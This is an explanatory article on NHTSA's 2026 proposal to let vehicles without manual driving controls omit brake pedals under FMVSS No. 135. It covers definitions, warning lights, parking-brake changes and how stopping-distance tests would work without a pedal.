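# NHTSA's June 2026 proposal to let driverless vehicles be built without brake pedals

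## Why does a car without a brake pedal break federal rules today?

The US brake standard for cars and other light vehicles, first issued in 1995, requires a foot-operated brake. A manufacturer therefore cannot lawfully sell a car without a brake pedal unless it holds an exemption. On 26 June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Department of Transportation agency that sets safety standards for new vehicles, published a proposal to drop this requirement for vehicles that only software can drive. Those vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances as other cars. NHTSA says the stopping-distance requirements serve the standard's primary safety purpose. The proposal is not binding, so the foot-brake requirement still applies.

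### Standards, certificates and recalls

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which every new vehicle sold in the United States must meet. Standards numbered in the 100 series are meant to prevent crashes and cover areas such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and tires, while those in the 200 series are meant to protect people in a crash.

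According to a 2019 NHTSA notice in the Federal Register, the Act requires a standard to be practicable, both technologically and economically, to meet the need for safety, and to be objective. To be objective, a standard's tests must give identical results under identical conditions, and compliance must be determined by measurement rather than opinion. This favours requirements that an engineer can measure or check by looking, such as a distance in metres or the presence of a pedal.

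No federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. As NHTSA (2016) explained in a letter to Google, the manufacturer itself certifies that the vehicle meets every standard in effect on the date of manufacture, and the agency enforces the standards by testing vehicles. The manufacturer does not have to run the tests that the standards describe, but it must exercise reasonable care and may not issue a certificate that it has reason to know is false or misleading in a material respect. If the certificate is wrong, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles and may face civil penalties. A manufacturer could argue that its simulations justified its confidence about stopping distance, but it has no such argument when a required pedal is missing.

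NHTSA can also use its defect authority to investigate and recall vehicles that pose an unreasonable safety risk, even if they meet every FMVSS, and many recalls start this way, according to *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a June 2026 briefing by the law firm Sidley. NHTSA promised to keep using this authority against unsafe behaviour by driving software in its press release on the proposal, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

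### Driverless cars with controls, and without

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The definition comes from SAE International, an engineering society that grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and it covers levels 3 and up. Cruise control and lane keeping are below level 3 because a person is still driving. At levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, but a level 4 system works only within set limits, such as in one city or below a certain speed.

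Federal law does not require anyone to show that an automated driving system (ADS) can drive before it goes on the road. NHTSA noted in the 2019 Federal Register notice that the existing standards have no provisions on the self-driving capability of an ADS and do not prohibit one. A car with an ADS raises no special certification problem as long as it keeps a means of manual control and conventional seating, and otherwise performs as the standards require.

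Most of Waymo's robotaxi fleet fits that description. The cars have a steering wheel and pedals, which nobody touches during a driverless ride. The law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) describes the cars as ubiquitous in parts of the cities that Waymo serves. One of its authors recently rode in a Waymo that could not change lanes because another Waymo was in the way.

Zoox and Tesla have gone further and designed vehicles to run without a driver. Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* says Zoox's robotaxi, which can travel in either direction, and Tesla's Cybercab lack human controls. Zoox received a capped exemption in July 2026. About a week after the proposal, Axios reported that Tesla had not applied for one for the Cybercab. Bloomberg News' *DOT Moves to Scrap Brake Pedal Rule for Autonomous Vehicles* says removing the pedal requirement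 could help companies including Zoox, Tesla and Waymo get purpose-built robotaxis on the road faster.

Keeping the controls avoids the legal problem, but there are safety and cost reasons to leave them out. Google told NHTSA in 2015 that occupants who could steer or brake might try to override the software, which Google believed would consistently make the better decision. Sidley mentions a related worry, that a passenger could press the pedal by accident. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), which amended crash-protection standards for vehicles without manual controls, estimated a saving of about $995 per vehicle, mainly from omitting the steering controls. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected at the time that NHTSA should not let manufacturers remove manual controls until vehicles with automated driving systems had been proved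 at least as safe. It considered the controls necessary for emergencies that no designer had foreseen.

Google's and the Center's arguments both depend on how well the software drives. The federal standards include a rule about the brake pedal but do not measure how well the software drives.

### What the brake standard requires

FMVSS No. 135 covers the service brake, which slows and stops a moving vehicle, and the parking brake, which holds a stopped one in place. NHTSA created the standard in the final rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems* (1995), which replaced Standard No. 105 for passenger cars.

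The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* currently applies to passenger cars of any weight manufactured since 1 September 2000. It also applies to multipurpose passenger vehicles (a class that includes most SUVs and minivans), trucks and buses manufactured since 1 September 2002, if their gross vehicle weight rating is 3,500 kilograms (7,716 pounds) or less. That rating is the maximum loaded weight the manufacturer specifies. Heavier vehicles of these types with hydraulic or electric brakes come under *Standard No. 105; Hydraulic and electric brake systems*. No. 135 therefore covers an ordinary-sized robotaxi but not a large driverless truck.

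Paragraph S5.3.1 of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135 requires that the driver's foot operate the service brakes and that the parking brake have a separate hand or foot control. The standard already allows brakes that run on electric power, and cars in which a wire carries the signal from the pedal to the brakes. It does not allow a car with no pedal, in which a computer sends that signal instead.

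Other requirements in the standard also depend on a human driver. Stopping distance is measured from the point at which force is applied to the brake control. Brake warning lights must be "in front of and in clear view of the driver". If the manufacturer uses a sound or a light to signal worn brake linings, the driver must be able to hear or see it from the driving position. In a car with no driver's seat, it is hard to say where the brake control and warnings should be, or how to test them.

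In 2019, NHTSA reviewed its reasons for requiring a foot-operated brake. Braking with the foot leaves both hands free for steering, and drivers know where to find the brake in an unfamiliar car. A leg can also apply more force than an arm, which was important before power brakes became common. The agency conceded that some of these reasons matter less now that the vast majority of new vehicles have power brakes. It was more cautious about dropping the requirement, because the pedal goes together with a reasoned expectation that a human driver will use it to avoid obstacles, and anyone removing the pedal has to consider what happens to that expectation.

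Federal standards also set hardware rules for equipment other than brakes. In a January notice, NHTSA said it had drafted many standards around test inputs and hardware designs suited to the technology of the 1970s or 1980s (Federal Register, 2026). But no FMVSS requires an accelerator pedal, as the agency confirmed to the trade magazine Commercial Carrier Journal in 2026. NHTSA also agreed in its 2016 letter that no FMVSS expressly requires a steering wheel, although some provisions on other equipment mention one. Axios's report that steering wheels are "still required for now" is therefore too simple.

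### Why the software cannot count as the foot

Google tried to solve the problem without changing the standard. In November 2015 it asked NHTSA to interpret the existing rules for a planned car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and Google's car would have had no such occupant. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat the references to a driver as inapplicable, read "driver" to mean the driving software, or take the left front seat as the driver's position whether or not the person in it could control anything.

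NHTSA replied in February 2016 that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is whatever does the driving, which in Google's design was the software. But the agency pointed out that software has no feet or hands, and that a car without a foot control would not comply with S5.3.1 as written, even if the software could meet every stopping distance in the standard. An interpretation can clarify a regulation but cannot contradict its plain language. Google would therefore need an exemption, or NHTSA would have to amend the standard through a rulemaking, the formal process of proposal, public comment and final decision.

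For some other provisions, such as those on the placement of controls and warning lights, NHTSA accepted the software as the driver but then found that it had no way to check compliance. Nobody had worked out what it means for a light to be "visible to" a computer. Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA cannot properly enforce a requirement it cannot test.

By 2019 NHTSA was using the foot-control requirement for brakes as its leading example of a standard that directly requires a manual control. It listed four options: keep the requirement for all vehicles, even where the control is redundant; abolish it for all vehicles; keep it for conventional vehicles but exclude those without manual controls; or write a separate requirement for the excluded vehicles, with a control that no human operates. Removing brake pedals from conventional cars was never a serious prospect, so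 any relief for driverless cars would have to distinguish between the two groups, and the regulations had no settled term for making that distinction.

### The definition of manually operated driving controls

In 2022, NHTSA chose to distinguish cars by what the manufacturer had installed in them. The presence of an ADS would have been a poor dividing line, because most of Waymo's cars have one and a person can still drive them. NHTSA also did not want to redefine "driver", because the word appears throughout the standards. The agency was amending only the crash-protection series and had not finished its research on the others.

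The 2022 rule defines "manually operated driving controls" as a system of controls that an occupant uses for "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of the vehicle's heading, speed, or both. To meet the definition, the controls must also be positioned so that an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone is doing so.

The second condition matters most for cars with an ADS. A steering wheel still counts when the software is driving and the person behind the wheel isn't using it. The word "occupant" excludes equipment that someone outside the vehicle uses to control it remotely. If the controls fold away, the rule treats the seat behind them as a driver's seat when they are out and as a passenger seat when they are stowed.

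In its comments, the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to limit the related definition of a driver's seat to conventional controls that are permanently attached in a fixed place. Tesla wanted the agency to allow for controls that might be removable or locked, or that might run on a phone or tablet inside the car. NHTSA rejected both requests, saying that it meant to cover traditional driving controls, not ones that nobody had yet developed. It also declined to address vehicles whose only manual control is a joystick. General Motors had raised a similar case, arguing that a single control that lets a technician move an otherwise driverless car across a parking lot should not count as a driving control. A manufacturer with such a design has less certainty about how the rules apply than one that installs a full set of controls or none.

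In 2022 the definition mainly determined which seats are driver's seats, and so which crash protection each seat needs. NHTSA has since used it more widely. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), a March proposal to drop the gear display in vehicles without manually operated driving controls, the agency said that any vehicle with those controls must still meet all existing safety requirements, whether or not it has an ADS. Sidley calls the definition the "linchpin" of the current amendments. The brake proposal relies on it in the same way, and would continue to require the foot-operated service brake and the hand- or foot-operated parking brake only in vehicles with manually operated driving controls.

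## What would the proposal change in the brake standard?

NHTSA would set separate requirements in FMVSS No. 135 wherever the current text assumes a driver. Vehicles with manually operated driving controls would keep today's rules on pedals and the location of the brake warning light, while vehicles without those controls would get different rules. Some amendments, including an important one on parking brakes, would apply to every vehicle the standard covers.

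Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a client alert from a US law firm, describes the amendments provision by provision. Sidley covers the same amendments and also the minor corrections. The table lists the main changes and the requirements that would stay the same.

| Subject | Rule today | Proposed rule with manually operated driving controls | Proposed rule without them |
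|---|---|---|---|
| Service brake | Foot control | Foot control | On-board systems activate the brake; no pedal needed |
| Parking brake | Hand or foot control | Hand or foot control | On-board systems activate the brake; no lever or pedal needed |
| Brake warning light | In clear view of the driver | In clear view of the driver | Visible from every designated seat |
| Warning light when the parking brake is on | Required | Required | Not required |
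| Parking brake mechanism | Friction type, with mechanical holding | Any type, with mechanical holding | Any type, with mechanical holding |
| Parking brake test | Five minutes on a 20 percent grade, facing both ways | Same | Same |
| Maximum stopping distances | Set for each test | Same | Same |

### Which cars could do without a pedal

NHTSA would require the brake pedal and parking brake control only in vehicles that have manually operated driving controls. Its argument is partly about safety. In the notice, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, the agency warned of "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". The argument is strongest for purpose-built robotaxis, because every seat is for passengers and a pedal would be at someone's feet. In a converted car, the operator can keep passengers out of the driver's seat.

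The proposal would allow, but not require, manufacturers to leave out pedals and emergency brake levers on vehicles meant only for automated driving. Jalopnik wrote that it would eliminate these controls completely, but Crowell & Moring more accurately describe the removal as an option for the manufacturer.

A manufacturer could not use the amendment to drop the brake pedal and keep the steering wheel. The 2022 definition of manual controls covers control of heading, speed, or both, so a car with a working steering wheel and no pedals would still count as having manual controls and would still need a foot brake. It is less clear how the rules would treat a car with a brake pedal and no steering wheel. The pedal gives an occupant some control over speed, which might put the car back under the rules for conventional vehicles. NHTSA left similar uncertainty in 2022 about cars whose only manual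 control is a joystick.

The proposal amends only the brake standard, so it doesn't change the provisions in other standards that mention a steering wheel. A manufacturer that wants to build a car with no manual controls still has to deal with those provisions separately. Summaries often describe the proposal more broadly, as removing "manual controls" in general. For example, S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *US Transportation Department proposes removing brake pedal requirement for automated vehicles* refers to changes that could support vehicles without "steering wheels or brake pedals".

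The foot-brake requirement would still apply to most of Waymo's current fleet. NHTSA said more broadly in its press release that it would retain "all existing standard requirements" for automated vehicles with manual driving controls. That is true of the pedal and the parking brake control, but the proposal would loosen the rule for the parking brake itself in automated vehicles both with and without manual controls.

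### Braking from inside the vehicle

If NHTSA only dropped the pedal requirement for vehicles without manually operated driving controls, a car with no controls of its own that a remote driver steers and brakes by radio would not need a pedal either, because the definition counts only controls that an occupant can use. Such a car might have nothing on board that could initiate braking.

The proposal would require on-board systems to activate both the service brake and the parking brake in vehicles without manual controls. This would exclude remote-command designs whose braking signal "can only be sent from outside the vehicle", according to the notice as quoted by the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026).

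Because of the word "only", a robotaxi whose own software can apply the brakes would comply, even if the company running it can also send a stop command from a control room. Ganesh M Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist, wrote in Automotive Testing Technology International in August 2026 that the proposal would strictly preclude external command signals, but the sentence that AAMVA quotes does not go that far. Sidley's wording, that the requirement precludes "reliance" on external signals, is closer to that sentence.

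Depending on a remote signal to brake would be unwise. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, so a half-second delay on the radio link adds about 14 metres to its stopping distance. If the connection fails, the brakes never receive the command.

AAMVA agrees that remote braking should not be the only way to brake the vehicle. It wants NHTSA to go further and require controls inside the vehicle that can start braking, with priority for manual controls in an emergency. It also argues that anyone who operates a vehicle remotely must hold the appropriate driving credentials. NHTSA could not settle the credentials question in this proposal because a brake standard governs equipment.

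### A definition of "service brake control"

The present standard repeatedly uses the phrase "service brake control" without defining it. Nobody needed a definition while the control was always a pedal, but several requirements depend on the phrase. For instance, paragraph S6.5.1 in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a car to meet every performance requirement for the service brakes, including those for a partly failed system, by use of the service brake control alone. In a car with no pedal, an engineer could not tell from the text which part to operate.

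NHTSA would define "service brake control" in two ways. In a vehicle with a driver, it is the brake pedal. In a vehicle without manually operated driving controls, it is the component that turns an electronic command from the automated driving system (ADS) into a physical input to the brakes. The proposal's example is a linear actuator, which moves a rod in a straight line. In an ordinary hydraulic brake, the rod could push the piston that pressurises the brake fluid, as the driver's leg does through the pedal.

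The proposed definition would avoid the problem that stopped Google in 2016. It treats the software as sending the command and the actuator as the control, so NHTSA would not need to interpret "foot" more broadly or redefine "driver".

In a car with hydraulic brakes and one actuator, there is little doubt about which component the definition covers. The definition is less clear for brake systems that have no fluid and use a separate electric motor at each wheel to press the pads against the disc. Such a car has four motors and usually at least one electronic unit that sends signals to them. Shete, in Automotive Testing Technology International, reads the definition broadly, as covering any physical or solid-state component that translates the command into mechanical input. On that reading, a manufacturer would have some choice about which component to name. This could affect the tests, because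 NHTSA would measure stopping distance from the transmission of the braking command and would let manufacturers specify the control input that replaces pedal force.

### Warning lights for people who cannot brake

The brake warning light must come on when the car loses brake fluid or pressure and when the anti-lock system has an electrical fault. In cars with the relevant equipment, it must also come on if electric brakes lose their power supply, if a circuit carrying the brake signal fails, or if regenerative braking (slowing the car with its electric motor, which recharges the battery) stops working. Applying the parking brake also turns on a warning.

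NHTSA would rename this the "brake system warning telltale", to match the term in FMVSS No. 101, the standard on controls and displays. The new name would make no practical difference, but the proposal would also require that, in vehicles without manually operated driving controls, occupants in every designated seating position be able to see the telltale clearly.

Some companies and other interested parties argued that a warning matters only to whoever is driving, so in a driverless car only the ADS needs to receive it. NHTSA "tentatively disagrees", in a passage quoted in The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals*. According to Sidley, NHTSA's reason is that passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. The Drive criticises the proposal for postponing passenger stop controls but considers the telltale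 rule one of the proposal's good ideas.

A warning light is most useful before the ride begins, when a passenger can still refuse to get in. Once the car is moving, the passenger has no brake to use and can at most ask the vehicle to stop, and NHTSA would not prescribe how passengers make that request. A driver who sees the same light in a conventional car can decide to pull over, but in a robotaxi the software or the company running it makes that decision.

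The position requirement could also affect cabin design. Under the present rule, the letters on the warning need be only 3.2 millimetres high, which is fine on a dashboard at arm's length. From two metres away, letters of that size span about 5.5 minutes of arc, just above the 5 that someone with standard 20/20 vision needs to read them. If NHTSA kept the minimum size, a warning could comply and still be hard to read from the farther seats, so a manufacturer would probably choose larger letters. A cabin with two rows of seats facing each other might need a second display, since a sign in front of one row is behind the other.

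NHTSA is also asking whether app notifications or alerts inside the vehicle would be a better way to tell passengers about brake faults. A notification could reach a customer before the car arrives, and a spoken alert would help a passenger who cannot see a light. But the notification would go to the person who booked the ride, who may not be in the car, so a child or guest might not get it. Notifications would also be harder to test than a light, which an engineer can check from each seat, because their delivery depends on the phone, its settings and the network. The Vehicle Safety Act requires objective tests, so NHTSA would have to control those conditions before it could accept an app in place of a light.

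Under the proposal, vehicles without manually operated driving controls would not have to show a telltale light when the parking brake is on because, according to Crowell & Moring, the automated driving system (ADS) monitors and controls the parking brake as part of normal operation. The light reminds human drivers not to set off with the brake applied, but a robotaxi passenger cannot release the brake and so has no use for the reminder.

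Another practical argument for the exception is that the present standard lets a manufacturer combine several warnings in one light that reads "Brake". If a robotaxi with a combined light applied its parking brake at every pick-up, the light would come on each time. Passengers could not tell a routine stop from a loss of brake fluid, and would soon learn to ignore the light.

### A parking brake that need not use friction

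The parking brake amendment has the widest reach because it would also apply to conventional cars. Paragraph S5.2 currently requires a parking brake "of a friction type with solely mechanical means to retain engagement". NHTSA would delete the friction requirement and keep the mechanical one.

A friction brake presses a pad or shoe against a disc or drum. Sidley mentions the obvious alternative, a mechanical drivetrain lock, which blocks the shafts and gears that turn the wheels. An ordinary automatic gearbox does this in "park" by dropping a metal catch into a toothed wheel.

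The friction requirement came from an older standard and dates from a time when drivers might need the parking brake as an emergency brake. Friction matters for that purpose because it lets a driver slow a moving car gradually, whereas a metal catch is made to hold a car that has already stopped. NHTSA argues that modern vehicles no longer need the parking brake as a back-up.

The rest of the standard supports the agency's position. No test in FMVSS No. 135 uses the parking brake to stop a moving car. To address brake failure, the standard tests the service brake with part of it disabled. After a single failure in a hydraulic circuit, for example, the remaining part must still stop the car from 100 km/h within 168 metres. Even so, the amendment would give up a possible backup. If a conventional car loses its service brakes completely, a friction parking brake may still slow it down, and a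 drivetrain lock would be a poor substitute. Such failures are much rarer in a system with two independent circuits than they were when one leak could disable all the brakes.

Sidley notes that manufacturers of conventional vehicles and equipment could benefit from the extra design freedom. They would not have to change existing friction brakes.

The performance test would stay the same. The parking brake must hold the vehicle still for five minutes on a 20 percent grade, first facing one way and then the other. A 20 percent grade rises 20 metres over a horizontal distance of 100 metres, which makes an angle θ of about 11.3 degrees. The force pulling a parked vehicle down the slope is its mass times gravitational acceleration times the sine of that angle. For a vehicle with a loaded mass of 2,000 kilograms:

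F = m × g × sin θ = 2,000 × 9.81 × 0.196 ≈ 3,800 newtons, or 3.8 kN

That force is roughly the weight of a 390-kilogram object. The tester loads the vehicle to its maximum rated weight, so a 3,500-kilogram vehicle, the standard's upper limit for SUVs and vans, would have to resist about 6.7 kN.

These figures help explain the appeal of a drivetrain lock. With wheels of 33 centimetres radius, a pull of 3.8 kN produces a total torque, or twisting force, of about 1,270 newton-metres, and friction brakes at the wheels have to resist all of it. Many electric cars have a reduction gear between the motor and the wheels. If its ratio is 9 to 1, a lock on the motor side has to resist only about 140 newton-metres, which a small, simple part can do.

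In the current test, the tester puts the transmission in neutral, so an automatic gearbox's park position does not help a car pass. A manufacturer that wanted to certify a drivetrain lock as its parking brake would need one that engages with the transmission in neutral, unless the final text changed that condition.

The separate requirement for mechanical holding excludes any brake that needs electricity to hold, even one that passes the five-minute test. Suppose a manufacturer used an electromagnet to clamp the brake pads. With a charged battery, the magnet could easily resist 3.8 kN for five minutes. If the battery then went flat or a wire broke, the clamping force would vanish. Ignoring rolling resistance, the 3.8 kN would accelerate the vehicle downhill at about 1.9 metres per second squared. After five seconds it would be 24 metres away and travelling at about 35 km/h.

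Crowell & Moring describe the excluded designs as "fully electric" parking brakes. That term does not cover the button-operated electric parking brakes in many current cars. In a typical button-operated design, a small motor turns a screw that clamps the pads and then switches off, and the screw's thread holds the clamp in place without current. The current standard already allows a parking brake to be applied electrically, as long as a mechanical part keeps it applied. An ADS could operate such a brake by sending the same signal as the button.

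Mechanical holding matters more in a car without controls. If a conventional car loses power on a hill, a driver may be there to press the brake pedal, but a robotaxi may be empty, and any passengers would have no pedal to press.

### Old tests and misprints

The remaining amendments have little to do with automation. NHTSA would delete test provisions that predate the adoption of anti-lock brakes, correct typographical errors in the figures for brake temperature and pedal force, and reword parts of the standard in plainer language.

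The proposal would probably delete two tests that, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, apply only to vehicles without anti-lock brakes. In one, a driver or a machine presses the brake pedal harder and harder until the wheels lock, to check that the front wheels lock before the rear wheels or at the same time. A car whose rear wheels lock first is liable to spin. A car that fails goes on to the other test, which measures the braking torque at each wheel. Both procedures specify how fast the tester must increase the force on the pedal, so if NHTSA deleted them, it would not have to write versions for cars without pedals.

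For the basic stop from 100 km/h, the current regulation specifies a starting brake temperature of "≤65 °C (149 °F), ≤100 °C (212 °F)" and a pedal force of "≤65N (14.6 lbs), ≤500N (112.4 lbs)". The first "≤" in each pair is almost certainly a misprint for "≥", and the intended ranges are 65 to 100 °C and 65 to 500 newtons. Another paragraph tells testers to warm up brakes that have not reached the "lower limit" of the specified temperature, which makes sense only if there is a lower limit. Read literally, the current text limits pedal force in an emergency stop to 65 newtons, about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object.

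### Costs, benefits and timing

NHTSA's abstract says the proposal would remove unnecessary regulatory burdens and costs "without detriment to vehicle safety". Neither the abstract nor the press release estimates the savings in dollars or the number of crashes or injuries avoided. In the press release, NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison said the agency's general approach to automated vehicles would reduce crashes and prevent deaths, but he was describing the whole programme, of which the brake proposal is one part.

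NHTSA's 2022 estimate of about $995 saved per vehicle is a poor guide to the value of this change, because most of that saving came from leaving out steering controls. A brake pedal and its linkage are simpler, and a manufacturer that removed them would also have some new expenses, such as warning displays readable from every seat. The total saving would depend largely on how many vehicles companies build without manual controls. The amendments would change little for a manufacturer that keeps the pedal.

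Neither the abstract nor the press release gives a date on which the changes would take effect.

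## How would the brakes be tested without a pedal to press?

For a car without a pedal, NHTSA would keep the stopping-distance limits but change the point where measurement begins. It would also replace pedal force with an input the manufacturer specifies. A passing result would prove more or less depending on which electronic signal the tester uses, and the proposal largely leaves that choice to the manufacturer.

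### The test today

The main test of the service brake is the stop with cold brakes. The tester first wears in the new brakes with 200 moderate stops from 80 km/h. The Code of Federal Regulations then sets out these steps:

1. The tester loads the car to its maximum rated weight and brings the brakes to between 65 and 100 °C. Thermocouples in the pads or shoes measure the temperature.
2. The driver takes the car to at least 106 km/h, lets it coast in gear to about 103 km/h and shifts into neutral.
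3. At 100 km/h the driver brakes to stop in the shortest distance achievable, pressing the pedal with between 65 and 500 newtons.
4. The tester measures the distance from the point where force is first applied to the brake control to the point where the car stands still.
5. The driver makes six stops. The car passes if at least one of them is no longer than 70 metres.

The tester repeats the stops with the car almost empty. The car must stay inside a lane 3.5 metres wide and must not rotate more than 15 degrees from the lane's centre line. No wheel may lock for longer than 0.1 seconds at speeds above 15 km/h. A locked wheel slides instead of rolling, and a car can't be steered while its front wheels are sliding.

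The ceiling of 500 newtons, about the weight of a 51-kilogram object, keeps a manufacturer from certifying a car that stops in 70 metres only when an unusually strong driver presses the pedal. An actuator removes that concern, but the force limits also help testers judge how much the brakes have weakened in the test with hot brakes.

### The distance limits

For cars that cannot reach 100 km/h, the cold-brake limit comes from a formula:

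S = 0.10V + 0.0060V²

S is the maximum stopping distance in metres and V is the test speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the first term is 10 metres and the second is 60 metres, which gives the 70-metre limit.

The first term works as an allowance for the time the brakes take to respond. A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres per second, so 10 metres is 0.36 seconds of travel, and the answer is 0.36 seconds at any other speed too. The second term is the distance a car needs if it then slows at a constant rate. With v for speed in metres per second, that rate is:

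a = v² / (2 × 60) = 27.8² / 120 ≈ 6.4 m/s²

A slow shuttle with a top speed of 70 km/h would take the test at 65 km/h, where the formula allows 31.9 metres.

The limits for hot brakes and for brakes with a fault have the same form, with a larger second term. The last column below gives the constant deceleration that each limit implies after the 0.36 seconds.

| Test from 100 km/h | Maximum distance | Formula | Implied deceleration |
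|---|---|---|---|
| Cold brakes | 70 m | 0.10V + 0.0060V² | 6.4 m/s² |
| Engine or drive motor off | 70 m | 0.10V + 0.0060V² | 6.4 m/s² |
| Anti-lock system failed | 85 m | 0.10V + 0.0075V² | 5.1 m/s² |
| Hot brakes, at least one of two stops | 89 m | 0.10V + 0.0079V² | 4.9 m/s² |
| System that balances braking between wheels failed | 110 m | 0.10V + 0.0100V² | 3.9 m/s² |
| One brake circuit or power unit failed | 168 m | 0.10V + 0.0158V² | 2.4 m/s² |

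Ganesh M Shete's August article in Automotive Testing Technology International gives 70 metres, 89 metres and the 0.1-second wheel-lock condition as the requirements for cars without pedals. All three match the current regulation.

Cars with electrically powered brakes, which may include robotaxis, face an additional test. The tester drains the battery that supplies the brakes to a low charge, and the car then makes ten stops from 100 km/h. At least two of those stops must be within 70 metres.

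### Where the measurement would start

For a car without a pedal, NHTSA would measure stopping distance from when the electronic braking command is sent. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency regards this as functionally equivalent to measuring from when force is first applied to a pedal.

With or without a pedal, the test would measure the brake system and not the driver. In a conventional car, the measured distance includes how far the car travels while the pedal's slack is taken up and brake pressure builds, but not while the driver notices a hazard and moves a foot. In a car without a pedal, it would include how far the car travels while the signal reaches the actuator and pressure builds, but not while the software decides to brake.

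If anything, the car without a pedal has a slight advantage, because software can request full braking in a single message, while a driver's foot needs a moment to build up force. Both would get the same 0.36-second allowance.

The word "transmitted" is ambiguous because a braking command may pass through several computers. One might plan the car's path, another might convert the plan into a rate of deceleration, and a third might convert that into brake pressure. If the measurement started with the last of these messages, any earlier delay would not count.

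Every 0.1 seconds of delay at 100 km/h adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance. The table shows the total stopping distance for two cars that brake at a constant rate after the delay. The delays and decelerations are illustrative.

| Assumed delay before braking | Car braking at 6.4 m/s² | Car braking at 8.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 m | 48.2 m |
| 0.1 s | 62.8 m | 51.0 m |
| 0.3 s | 68.3 m | 56.6 m |
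| 0.5 s | 73.9 m | 62.1 m |

Suppose the weaker car has a total delay of 0.5 seconds, of which 0.2 seconds pass before the last message goes out. The car fails if its stopping distance is measured from the first message (73.9 metres) but passes if it is measured from the last (68.3 metres), even though it needs the same amount of road to stop. The stronger car passes either way, and would still pass with a delay of almost 0.8 seconds.

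NHTSA's claim of equivalence therefore holds if the measurement starts when the command leaves the automated driving system (ADS), but it is harder to defend if a manufacturer can pick a later message. The tests also differ in practice, because a laboratory can fit its own force sensor to a pedal but has to get the time of an electronic message from the car's own network. The laboratory would then have to match that time to its distance measurements, and an error of 0.05 seconds would shift the measured stopping distance by 1.4 metres.

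### What counts as full braking?

The current test requires the driver to stop as quickly as possible, an instruction that isn't exact enough for software. According to Shete's article in Automotive Testing Technology International, under the proposal the manufacturer would specify the test input, in place of the pedal-force requirements.

Shete adds that the industry has not agreed on which signal corresponds to a human driver's panic stop. Depending on the design, it could be a target deceleration rate, a requested braking torque, or an actuator position. He expects that manufacturers will have to define a "maximum input" and convince compliance auditors that it represents a worst-case emergency stop.

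If a vehicle has working anti-lock brakes, the exact strength of the braking command may matter little. *Consumer Braking Information*, an archived NHTSA web page, describes tests in which drivers were supposed to press the pedal with 500 newtons of force but sometimes reached about 2,000. The extra force did not affect the stopping distance because the anti-lock system had taken control. Any electronic command strong enough to activate the anti-lock system should likewise produce about the same stopping distance.

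Driverless cars complicate this because their software may never brake that hard. NHTSA-funded track trials ran into the problem before the agency published its proposal. *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues, 2025) describes work at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute with a converted 2013 Cadillac SRX, and further trials with three unnamed companies developing driverless vehicles.

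For the Cadillac, the researchers wrote a script that aimed for a deceleration of 5.5 m/s². A car that slows at that rate from 100 km/h, with no delay, stops in 70 metres. They acknowledged that a test with such a target may not show the car's hardest braking, which it might need in a real emergency.

One company's vehicle had two brake systems. The company had set up the primary one to comply with No. 135 but limited its braking for comfort and control. In two of three ordinary test stops, the vehicle slowed at only 25 to 35 percent of the highest deceleration recorded in the trials. When the testers cut the high-voltage power, the fallback software braked more than twice as hard as in an ordinary stop. Another company's vehicle eased off the brakes near the end of a normal stop to smooth it, but held maximum torque after the primary brake failed, and it stopped sooner with the fault than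 without it.

A car whose software limits braking for comfort can still meet the legal limit if it stops within 70 metres. But the present standard calls for the shortest stopping distance achievable, which a test of that software would not show. NHTSA could preserve this requirement by defining the specified input as the strongest braking command the vehicle accepts. If the agency allowed any input that produced a pass, the test would show only that the car can stop within the limit.

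### How would an outside laboratory send the command?

To test a conventional car's brakes for NHTSA, a laboratory needs a driver and a force sensor. A car without manual controls has no pedal to press, and the laboratory also needs another way to accelerate the car, let it coast, shift it into neutral and keep it in its lane during the test.

Stowe and colleagues tried two solutions on the Cadillac: a video-game steering wheel and pedals at the front passenger seat, and a script that sent commands straight to the car's motion-control system. Both could carry out the test. In trials at reduced speed, the script's stopping times were more consistent, with a standard deviation within 3 percent of the mean, compared with 8 percent for both the game controls and the car's normal pedals.

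Remote control was less reliable. An operator standing outside one company's vehicle had to judge its speed and braking by eye. By the report's measure, one stop took about 50 percent longer than the scripted stops and another about 50 percent less, partly because it was difficult to tell when hard braking had started.

All of these methods needed access to the vehicle's internal systems. One company was building a plug-in steering wheel and pedals that would let a laboratory run the current procedure almost unchanged. The equipment was not ready for the full test, so the company demonstrated it at about 37 km/h with the anti-lock system off. Even with the finished equipment, someone would have to match pedal force to the braking torque requested from each vehicle. The researchers concluded that an outside party could not yet do this without the manufacturer's help.

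Writing about the proposal, Shete similarly concludes that independent laboratories will need "comprehensive access to proprietary signal dictionaries", the lists of what each message on a car's internal network means. With these lists, a laboratory could send its own braking commands and record the car's response.

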